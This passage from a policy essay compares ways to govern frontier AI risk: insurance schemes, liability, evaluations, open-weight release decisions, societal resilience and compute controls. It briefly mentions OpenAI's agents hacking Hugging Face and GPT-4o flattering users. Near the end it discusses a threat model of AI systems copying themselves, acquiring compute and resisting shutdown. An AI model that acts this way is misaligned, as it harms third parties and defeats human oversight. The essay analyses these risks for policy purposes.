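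To get cover from AIUC, a customer has to meet the company's own safety standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. This is much closer than a yearly questionnaire to the theory of insurance as a private regulator. But AIUC helps set the standard and profits from selling policies to those who meet it, so it has a reason to keep the standard strict enough to limit claims but easy enough to attract customers.

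A $50 million insurance limit is enough to cover many harmful mistakes by a business that uses AI. It would have covered a tenth of the cost of the hypothetical $500 million attack on hospitals that used a small firm's hacking model, if any insurer had been willing to cover that firm.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Frontier developers need much larger policies, and insurers don't want to sell them. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the newspaper's sources disagreed about the figure. Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for that settlement.

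On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe its main risks. It warned that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It also warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

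Companies have a legal incentive to list even remote risks in such filings, because investors can sue over risks they weren't told about. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but better evidence about what coverage is available, since Anthropic buys these policies and knows what insurers have offered it.

A developer that can't buy enough insurance can set aside its own money for losses. Some large companies do this through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives. A captive can help a company plan for moderate losses, but it adds little money for victims unless it buys outside reinsurance. It also can't act as an independent check on its owner.

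### The precedent of cyber insurance

The best-known case against relying on insurers is *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy. It draws on the history of cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand that market, hoping insurers would work out which security measures prevented attacks and charge less to companies that used them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve security.

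Cyber insurers lacked data because companies hid many attacks, and the data they had soon went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and some doubled or tripled their premiums. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires to judge a customer's security. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have old accounts without it. Insurers that asked for proper inspections risked losing customers to less demanding competitors. Many therefore based premiums mainly on a customer's revenue and industry, so better security saved the customer little or nothing.

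Insurers also found that they could reduce claims without reducing harm. After an attack, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes kept investigators' findings out of written reports, because victims might use the reports in court. This limited the customer's liability but made it harder for the customer and the insurer to learn from the attack.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurance to repeat these failures, though not for every risk. Crashes of self-driving cars are frequent and hard to hide, so insurers can collect data on them and set premiums to match the risk. But if a criminal uses AI to write malware, the victim's insurer may never know that AI was involved. For an AI-assisted biological attack, insurers would have no large set of past cases to learn from.

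However, some evidence suggests that insurers can learn to regulate. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication common. Trout adds that cyber insurers have recently agreed on several security measures to require, and that many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form. But this took insurers about 20 years, and AI developers may release dozens of new models in that time.

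Schwarcz and Wolff make the stronger argument about what happens by default, but they do not show that insurers must fail, since the insurers they studied competed for customers, covered thousands of very different companies and had little reliable data. A different market might work better, which is the basis of Trout's reply.

### Trout's conditions for success

Trout agrees that an ordinary insurance market would probably fail to control the risks from frontier AI, and proposes that one specialised insurer cover a few large developers against catastrophes. This insurer could afford experts to test models and inspect laboratories, and it wouldn't lose customers to a less strict competitor.

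Governments would have to make clear who is liable, preferably without requiring victims to prove negligence, so that insurers spend money on preventing accidents rather than on lawyers. American workers' compensation followed this pattern. In the 1910s, states made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers then sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved in those years, so insurers were not solely responsible for the decline. Governments would also have to require developers to report incidents. CSIS suggests that part of this reporting system be voluntary and anonymous, like the American programme through which pilots report near misses.

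Trout responds to the problem of crude prices by arguing that an insurer can charge more to a developer that releases more powerful models or serves more customers, even if it can't tell which developer is safer. Each developer then has a reason to slow down until it can show that its models are safe enough. These prices use the same crude measures, such as company size, that Schwarcz and Wolff criticise. They could reduce the amount of risky activity, but they wouldn't reward a developer for making a particular model safer.

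Insurers could base premiums on a developer's revenue, number of users and results on dangerous capability tests, so they don't need to know how much compute it used. But they can only influence companies that want or need insurance.

### Compulsory cover

One way to make developers need insurance is to require it by law, as nearly all American states do for drivers. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance. Trout warns against a broad requirement with low limits, because companies could meet it with a cheap policy for routine accidents or with a captive. Trout would instead require cover only for catastrophes, with high limits, and would not allow pure captives.

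The limit matters a great deal. Take the developer whose model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and which could halve that chance with safeguards costing $300 million. If the law requires $20 billion of cover, the insurer's expected payment is

0.1% × $20 billion = $20 million.

The safeguards reduce this by only $10 million. The developer won't buy them to get a $10 million discount, and an insurer that cares only about its own money has no reason to insist on them either. The policy's limit would have to exceed $600 billion before the savings covered the cost. A $20 billion policy would still give the developer a reason to adopt, and the insurer a reason to require, any equally effective precaution that costs less than $10 million. There may be many such precautions.

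The policy would also be expensive. At the 8% return investors wanted in the earlier example, keeping $20 billion available costs $1.6 billion a year, about 5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. The insurer must keep nearly the same amount available whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 0.05%, so most of the premium would stay the same even if the developer installed safeguards. Compulsory cover would therefore act partly as a tax on building dangerous models, slowing developers down more than it improved their precautions.

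Insurers might also refuse to sell such policies at any price. Requiring insurance would then amount to a ban unless the government provided cover itself or made insurers offer it jointly.

### The American nuclear model

Private insurers were unwilling to cover nuclear power by themselves in the 1950s, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The current version, which Congress has extended to 2065, has three main parts:

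- The operator of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
- If an accident costs more, all operators pay into a shared pool, up to about $166 million for each of their reactors. With about 95 reactors, this adds almost $16 billion.
- The law caps liability at the total, a little over $16 billion. Congress promises to consider further compensation but doesn't guarantee any.

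The pool costs operators little until an accident happens. Instead of setting aside $16 billion in advance, they pay it afterwards, at no more than about $25 million per reactor each year. The pool also gives every operator a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

Trout sees nuclear insurance as evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government study estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right, though serious accidents are so rare that this is weak evidence, and the two estimates may not have counted quite the same events. Nuclear insurers also inspect plants and rate their safety, and serious incidents have since fallen by more than 90%. But a powerful federal regulator and the industry's own inspectors also oversaw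 the plants, so the insurers' separate contribution is hard to measure.

CSIS objects that AI is much harder to insure in this way. The reactors' locations are known, one agency supervises them, and an accident happens in one place. But companies have built AI models into millions of business processes, and one flaw can cause losses in all of them. This objection is convincing against a scheme that covers every business using AI, but weaker against one limited to a handful of frontier developers, whose identities are also known.

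The cap is the least attractive part to copy. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation for the Fukushima accident would total 7.9 trillion yen, or about $70 billion at the time, more than four times what the American scheme would pay. An AI developer worth $100 billion might welcome a cap of $16 billion, since its owners would keep the rest after a catastrophe. Liability would then give the developer less incentive to be careful than it does now.

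### A mutual owned by frontier developers

A mutual is an insurer that its customers own. Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed one for frontier AI developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026). The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. AIUC, Trout's employer, might win business from a mutual that needed help with standards or audits.

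AI developers could insure one another through a mutual, as nuclear plant operators do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves. Engineers at one AI developer would understand another's mistakes better than an ordinary insurer would. American law exempts insurance from many antitrust rules, which might let competitors agree on standards, but they could not use the mutual to shut out a new rival without good reason.

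A mutual's effect on how careful its members are depends on how well they watch each other. If five equal members share a $10 billion loss that one of them caused, that member pays $2 billion instead of the full $10 billion, so it has less reason to be careful. The other four also pay $2 billion each, which gives them a new reason to inspect it. The arrangement may prevent more accidents than liability alone if the inspections are thorough and the mutual can raise a careless member's premium, but fewer if members are afraid to reveal trade secrets or prefer to go easy on each other.

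A related proposal in Lawfare would avoid some of this problem. Developers would share only the damages that the responsible company couldn't pay. A careless developer would therefore lose everything it had before its competitors paid anything, and those competitors would still have a reason to watch it. The proposal is based on a system in American states in which surviving insurers help pay the customers of an insurer that has failed. Developers would have to pay for another company's mistake without having agreed to do so, so the proposal would probably face more political opposition than a voluntary mutual.

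### A government backstop

Governments have often taken over the part of a risk that private insurers won't accept. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and some building projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without that cover. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back by limiting their losses. Insurers pay the first losses, and the government pays 80% of the rest, up to a total of $100 billion a year. Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after bombings in London.

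Cheap public cover can create moral hazard on a large scale. American insurers pay nothing in advance for the terrorism backstop, and the July report by AIUC and its partners cites evidence that this has made them less careful. For AI, the report suggests that developers first buy about $500 million of private cover, then share an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the government paying only for losses above that. CSIS supports this order but wants Congress to wait for better loss data. The CSIS report received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent safety verifiers like those the report recommends.

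Congress would have to define an AI catastrophe before one happened. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck filed a $1.4 billion claim, but its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The dispute spent years in court and was settled only in January 2024. An AI disaster could cause longer disputes, since nobody may be able to prove which model contributed to it, or how much.

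Insurers could prepare for AI disasters by estimating the cost of hypothetical ones. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the federal government require such estimates for severe AI risks, as it already does for terrorist attacks. These estimates are cheap to produce and could show how many policies one faulty model would affect, though not how likely such a disaster is.

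Investors could provide some of the money through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends for risks too large for ordinary insurance. Investors buy a bond and earn high interest, but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Hurricane bonds appeal to them partly because a hurricane rarely affects the rest of their investments. A disaster caused by AI could also bring down technology shares, so investors would probably want higher interest.

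### Losses that would remain unpaid

The table shows how much each scheme would leave unpaid, before victims try to collect from the developer itself, in three cases: the $500 million attack on hospitals carried out with the 12-employee firm's model, a $20 billion accident caused by a frontier developer, and a $1 trillion catastrophe. The sizes of the compulsory policy, the industry pool and the mutual are assumptions.

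| Scheme | Attack on hospitals ($500 million) | Frontier accident ($20 billion) | Catastrophe ($1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist policy of $50 million | $450 million, if the firm has a policy | $19.95 billion | Almost everything |
| Compulsory cover of $20 billion for frontier developers | Everything | Nothing | $980 billion |
| Nuclear model with $500 million of insurance and a $20 billion pool | Everything | Nothing | About $980 billion |
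| Frontier developers' mutual with $50 billion | Everything | Nothing | $950 billion |
| Backstop on the terms of the terrorism act | Everything, if the firm has no policy | Mostly the part that developers did not insure | At least $900 billion |

Victims of the catastrophe could still sue a developer worth $100 billion for some of the losses that insurance doesn't cover, except under the nuclear model, where the liability cap would prevent it. A legislature could require small firms to buy insurance too, and an insurer might then refuse to cover a firm that trains a model for hacking. But that firm could operate without insurance, as some drivers do, and a regulator would have to find it before enforcing the law.

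All of these schemes depend on a developer being liable. If criminals attack a hospital using an open-weight model from an uninsured foreign company, there may be no policy to claim on. The hospital's own cyber insurance is more useful here because it can pay for repairs and lost income no matter who was at fault, unless the policy excludes AI or attacks by foreign states. But the hospital can't require anything of the developer, so this kind of insurance compensates the victim without making the model safer.

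## Which mechanism still works in which situation?

Evaluations, intermediaries, liability and insurance can all influence a domestic company that sells access to its model. They have less effect on a foreign company, unless it needs local customers or suppliers. If a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders can act only if the company or a law gives them access. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, hardly anything can stop them from using it, so governments have to act before release or make likely targets harder to attack.

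| | Domestic company selling access | Foreign company serving users from abroad | Open-weight model on private hardware | Model used only inside a domestic company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can detect the danger | Regulators and evaluators, if they know about the model | Anyone who can buy access, but only with the safeguards on | Anyone with enough hardware, once the weights are public | Staff, and outsiders whom the company or a law lets in |
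| Who can stop it beforehand | The developer, or a regulator with the necessary powers | The developer or its home government; other states can only block access | The developer before publication; almost nobody afterwards | The developer; a government only if its laws cover unreleased models |
| Who can punish it | Courts and regulators | States where the company has assets or customers | Courts, if police find the attacker or the developer is within reach | Courts, once someone outside is hurt |
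| Who pays | The developer and its insurer, up to what they have | Local business partners; the developer, if victims can reach its assets | Mostly the victims and their own insurers | The developer and its insurer, up to what they have |
| Reliance on concentrated compute | Low | High, if a state wants to cut off the company's chips | Low for small models; some for the largest, which need many chips | High for finding hidden projects; low if inspectors have access |

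### Companies at home and abroad

The entries for a domestic company are too optimistic for the largest and smallest firms. A frontier developer is easy to find but can't pay for a catastrophe. The hypothetical 12-employee firm that sells a hacking model can pay for very little, and a regulator may never hear of it. The power to stop a model also varies by jurisdiction. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, while Congress has so far only discussed a power to block one before release.

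Preventing harm is the hardest part of regulating a foreign company. Blocking a service protects the residents who would have used it, which is enough if the complaint is about their privacy, but it does much less against crime. If France blocks a foreign model that is good at hacking, a gang in a third country can still use it to attack a French hospital.

If a gang uses an AI service run by a foreign company, only that company, its home government or its suppliers can cut the gang off. Chip suppliers have the most leverage, because the company needs chips every day to serve its users. Control of compute therefore matters more here than it does for a domestic company, which a regulator can fine directly. The leverage disappears if the foreign company can buy enough good chips in its own country.

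### A model that never leaves its developer

A company that uses a model only internally has no customers to complain about it, and app stores and payment companies have nothing to refuse. The company can still be liable if the model harms someone outside it, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. But the company may use the model to speed up its research and build a more dangerous successor. Nobody can sue over this until the successor hurts someone, and it may then be impossible to prove how much the first model contributed.

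Barnett counts such a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it can't do great harm itself. The incentive to build it may be especially strong, because it is less obviously dangerous than a model that can design a weapon.

Detection depends mostly on people inside the company. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large frontier developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law applies only above its compute threshold, and the developers write the assessments themselves.

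Barnett would go further and require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips. Barnett also gives the option of stationing permanent inspectors at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Unlike the METR staff at Anthropic, these inspectors would not need the company's consent.

None of these mechanisms works on a company in a country that refuses inspections. Other governments would have to look for its chips from outside, and Barnett mentions using satellite images, power infrastructure and supply-chain records. These can reveal a large data centre but not what its models can do. Compute is still one of the few things an outside government can observe, so a project that needs only a few chips could escape notice.

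An internal model can also become public if thieves copy its weights. Everyone else is then in much the same position as after an open-weight release, except that they may not know about the theft. For a dangerous internal model, good security at the developer and its cloud provider is therefore more useful than any later attempt to find the copies.

### How the mechanisms depend on one another

An evaluator can find that a model is dangerous without having the power to stop its release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their joint test on 23 July. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot then released the weights as promised. The test had found the model well behind the best closed models at the hardest exploits, so the results were not a strong reason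 to stop the release. Even if they had been, neither institute could have ordered a Chinese company to withhold the weights.

An intermediary like a cloud provider or bank can close an account within minutes, but it needs a reason, such as a test result, a police request or a government order. A government order also helps protect the intermediary if the customer sues.

Liability needs evidence of what the model did and a defendant who can pay. Evaluations can supply some of the evidence, for example by showing that the developer knew about a dangerous ability, and insurance can supply some of the money. But companies have little reason to buy liability insurance unless they expect to be liable, and insurers can't set sensible prices without data on past losses. Those data come from incident reports and claims, so weak liability also leaves insurers with less data because it leads to fewer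 claims.

Because of these links, adding mechanisms may reduce risk less than it seems. Suppose a regulator, cloud providers and insurers would each stop 80% of dangerous models. If their failures were independent, only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of dangerous models would get past all three. Now suppose that all three rely on the same evaluation, which misses 30% of dangerous models. They can't act on the models it misses, so the share that gets through is

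30% + 70% × 0.8% ≈ 31%.

A fourth mechanism that relied on the same evaluation would barely change this. If whistleblowers or another separate source of information revealed half of the missed models, the share would fall to about 16%.

### Decisions before the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

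*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers should set stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. A closed model with a dangerous ability may be acceptable if its safeguards prevent most misuse. The same ability is riskier in an open-weight model, because anyone can remove its safeguards, so developers should take extra precautions at a lower test score.

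The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. It is useful that a leading open-weight developer accepts this principle, since stricter limits would restrict its own releases. But the framework is voluntary, and Z.ai competes with companies that may ignore it.

A test before release also has to consider how other people could modify the model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test from August 2025. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold and rated below its "High" level for biological risk. This was good evidence that the release added little danger at the time, but a better-funded team, or someone with later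 techniques, might still make the same weights more capable.

### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to make an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous before releasing it. The model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. As Moonshot increased this training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in a late stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot then removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

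Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Moonshot's in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the other models' scores.

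| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The extra training would have raised Kimi's score by 57.2 percentage points, but Moonshot removed the security material, which reduced the gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Some of that material may have slipped through, but much of the remaining gain probably comes from general programming skill, which a developer that sells a programming assistant can't remove.

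Few developers publish this kind of comparison, and it would be useful if others did, but the test and the figures are Moonshot's own. The clearest outside evidence is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports results from three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June, and neither model completed the hardest network. AISI published these results in December, more than a month after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public.

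Moonshot argues that open weights should not extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's result is roughly consistent with this. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams that check old software for flaws. That benefit is real, especially for organisations such as the EU's cybersecurity agency that have to wait months for the best closed models.

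Moonshot's rule falls short because it limits an open model only relative to closed ones. As closed models become better at hacking, the rule allows open models to follow a few months later, however much damage they could do by then.

### Whether the removal survives further training

People who download a model can keep training it, which may restore an ability the developer removed. How easily they can do this depends partly on when the developer removed it. Methods that suppress knowledge after training tend to leave much of it in the model, and a little more training can restore it. If the developer filters a subject out of the data before training, the model learns less about it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

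In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering training data. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the data. At regular intervals during training, they also adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how much medical text the model needed in later training to predict medical articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

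| Method, for a model with about one billion parameters | Medical text needed, compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 1 |
| Filtering, then suppression after training | 1.5 |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 20 |

The advantage of suppression during training grew with model size, which is encouraging. But even the best result corresponds to only about two million tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the original training data. The model did remain worse at medical questions for longer than this figure suggests. The model is also far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so nobody knows whether the trend continues at that scale.

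More computing time adds little to the cost of restoring an ability. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the main obstacle may be getting good training data, which could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work, enough to stop a beginner but not a state. If so, removing an ability will probably work better for biology than for hacking, because data on dangerous pathogens are scarce and need experts to interpret, while descriptions of software flaws are public because defenders need them.

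Another limitation of Moonshot's measure is that it removed material from the later stages of training and kept Kimi K3's base, whereas the more durable methods act during pre-training. The comparison also covers the model as released, not after further training by others, so the 9.5 points are better seen as the most the removal achieved than as a lasting reduction.

### What is left once the weights are public

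The size of the largest models still gives intermediaries some influence. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

That is true of attackers who buy their own chips, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But attackers can also rent ten chips by the hour for the price of a restaurant meal. The provider could then refuse them if it had a reason to, though ten chips is far below the roughly 760 at which the American remote-access rule applies. The provider's influence depends on the model being large, so it will shrink as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models that run on a single private machine.

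Developers can use licences to influence some of the companies that host open models. Kimi K3's licence places commercial obligations on companies that sell the model as a service and earn more than a certain amount. A developer could use the same kind of clause to require hosts to check their customers. Large hosts would probably comply to avoid a lawsuit, but a criminal who runs the model privately would not.

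According to Tse and colleagues, even an honest company that adapts an open model can accidentally weaken its safeguards by training it on ordinary, harmless data, and the original developer can't make anyone install a correction. Such a company is often within reach of local courts, so liability can give it a reason to test its version. The authorities can still prosecute people who use a model for crimes, as they could before AI, but only if they can identify them.

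### Societal resilience

If a state can't keep a dangerous model away from criminals, it can try to make their attacks fail or do less damage. Goemans and colleagues call this societal resilience and see it as a complement to controls on developers and cloud providers. Societal resilience doesn't require knowing which model an attacker used, how much compute went into it or where its developer is.

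Screening DNA orders is one example. Even with perfect instructions from a model, someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may still need to order pieces of its genetic material from a company that synthesises DNA. The company can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

The US government's AI Action Plan requires researchers with federal funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders properly. These researchers are among the customers least likely to be terrorists, so the rule works mostly by giving suppliers a commercial reason to screen everyone. A terrorist can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening would be more effective if the law required it of every supplier, including those that sell machines for making DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

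Software patches do a similar job for cyberattacks. Defenders who get the best closed models first can use them to find flaws and repair them before open-weight models are equally capable. AISI has estimated that lag at four to seven months in cyber ability. Its value depends on how quickly organisations install patches. If the number of unpatched computers halves every h months, the share still vulnerable after t months is

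2^(−t/h).

If the share of computers that are still vulnerable halves every month, it falls to 6% after four months and less than 1% after seven. If it halves every three months, 40% are still vulnerable after four months and 20% after seven. Slow patching has serious consequences even without AI. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited two months later, but the worm still disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts.

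This calculation also assumes that defenders find the flaws before attackers do. Evaluations can help by showing which kinds of attack will soon become easy. Open-weight models help too, because a hospital can run one on its own network without sending confidential data to anyone.

Resilience works best where an attack has to pass through a point that defenders control, such as a DNA order or an unpatched server. Defenders have no such point for fake images or large-scale persuasion. Open weights also make both harder to trace, because users can remove the marks that identify content as AI-made.

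### Barnett's case for controlling training

Barnett doubts that measures like these would be enough for the most dangerous models. Developers make many copies of a model during training, on different chips and at different stages. If a government ordered a developer to delete a model, the developer could not prove to another country that no copy remained. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem. Because a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train, preventing the training is much easier than controlling the model afterwards.

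Barnett describes an international agreement that would ban training above a compute threshold. Countries would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. Nuclear arms treaties offer some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust.

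Better algorithms would weaken the plan, just as they make today's thresholds go out of date. If they let someone train a dangerous model on a small cluster, monitoring data centres would no longer contain the danger. Barnett therefore wants the agreement to restrict research that improves AI capabilities or makes distributed training easier. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly, but a state could hide a programme, and inspectors would learn much less from interviews if AI systems did the research themselves.

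Barnett argues that strong restraint requires control of training compute. This is convincing if a dangerous model can run on a few chips and one copy is enough to cause a disaster. Even then, such control might not last, and weaker measures could still be useful. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may not suit governments that would settle for much less certainty, for example by relying mainly on liability or company reports.

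### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The paper by Goemans and colleagues supports combining controls on companies, cloud providers and AI systems with societal resilience, and accepting that some risk will remain. This differs from Barnett's plan, which the paper does not address. Whether the combined approach is good enough depends above all on how bad a single failure would be.

Suppose that 10,000 groups can run a dangerous model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is

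1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Suppose there would be one disaster a year on average, and a mixture of weaker controls prevents nine in ten. The yearly chance of a disaster falls to about 10%, but the chance of at least one over ten years is about 63%, the same as in a single year without the controls. Reducing the average from one a year to one a decade is a great success if the disaster is a $500 million attack on hospitals, but if it is a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people, the mixture mostly postpones it.

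The two approaches also address different threats. Screening and patching assume that a person uses AI to carry out an attack that defenders can recognise. Barnett also worries about AI systems that could copy themselves to new computers, obtain more computing power and resist being shut down. Patches might slow such a system, but it might use a method that defenders had not prepared for. It is unclear how soon such systems could exist.

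The two approaches also differ in how much they rely on early warning. A mixture of controls improves with experience, as insurers collect claims, courts decide cases and companies repair the flaws that attackers used. This works if smaller accidents come before the largest one. Barnett argues that nobody knows how to recognise the point after which restraint becomes impossible, so governments should prepare early. Some preparations, such as tracking chips and testing capabilities, would be useful under either approach. A ban on training would sacrifice much more than these preparations if the danger turned out to be smaller than feared.

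Finally, the approaches need different amounts of international cooperation. A country can patch its hospitals' computers and regulate its own DNA suppliers without other countries' agreement. Barnett's agreement would need at least the United States and China, and Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept the necessary inspections today. A government that agrees with Barnett about the danger would therefore still need the weaker measures while it negotiated.
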